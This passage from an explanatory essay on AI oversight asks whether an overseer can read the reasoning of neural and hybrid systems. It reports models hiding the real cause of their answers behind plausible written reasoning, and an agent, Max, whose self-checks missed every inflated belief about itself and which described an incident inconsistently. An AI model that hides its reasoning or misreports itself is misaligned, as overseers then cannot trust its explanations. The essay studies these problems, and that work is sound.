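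Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models found it much harder to hide their intentions when a task was too complex to do without writing out the steps. A hint can change a model's answer without appearing in the written reasoning, but a model may need to write down a long plan to carry it out. These studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates may no longer apply, but they show that plausible, readable reasoning isn't enough to establish what caused an answer.

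OmegaClaw's agent Max provides a similar warning about a system's beliefs about itself. By its own account, its check of seven such beliefs missed all the inflated ones. The theorem that Goertzel added in response assumes compulsory checks that compare what the agent believes in different contexts, whether or not it has noticed a problem. It limits the total amount of hidden dishonesty only if

λθ > B

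Here θ is the share of hidden contradictions that the checks expose, λ is the penalty for dishonesty, and B is a cost of honest repair. If the checks expose nothing, θ is zero and no penalty is large enough. Max estimated θ at 2/7 once a colleague had challenged its beliefs, which would require a penalty of more than 3.5 times B. That estimate means little because it is based on a single incident that Max described inconsistently, but the theorem's general implication is sensible, since neither training nor penalties can remove faults that nobody detects. According to Max, its existing scheduled check compared its stored memories with records of what happened, and did not look for contradictions between contexts.

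### The case for partial readability

Hybrid designers don't claim that an overseer can read everything. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of an advanced AGI, and aim only to improve the odds that it behaves well. They argue that explicit goals are a better framework than a close copy of the human brain, since people often act unethically and nobody knows how a human-like goal system would change with much greater intelligence or a different body. Goertzel argues similarly for OmegaClaw, hoping that its architecture will expose failures of honesty and let the agent notice them itself, though Max's new checks were not yet running when he wrote.

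Marconato and colleagues add that hybrid systems can still be useful when they learn reasoning shortcuts. Many designs guarantee that the final answer is consistent with the rules and the reported concepts, even with a shortcut. A shortcut may do no harm if someone needs only accurate answers under familiar conditions, but it becomes a problem when people rely on the explanations or reuse the concepts elsewhere.

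The best argument for partial readability may be that it gives an overseer something definite to test. If a car's software has an output called "pedestrian", an engineer can show it pictures of people standing beside green lights and check within an hour whether the name is right. In a purely neural system, someone would first have to find the pattern that responds to pedestrians, if there is one. A readable rule also shows which mistakes would change the car's behavior. If the rule is to stop for pedestrians or red lights, an overseer can work out that swapping the two labels would never show up in the driving record.

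The benefit depends on someone running the tests. A passenger who hears "I stopped because the light was red" has no reason to doubt it if the car stopped in the right place, and may trust the car more than one that gave no explanation. If the network has swapped its concepts, that extra trust is misplaced, and the error could go unnoticed until someone installs the same network in an ambulance.
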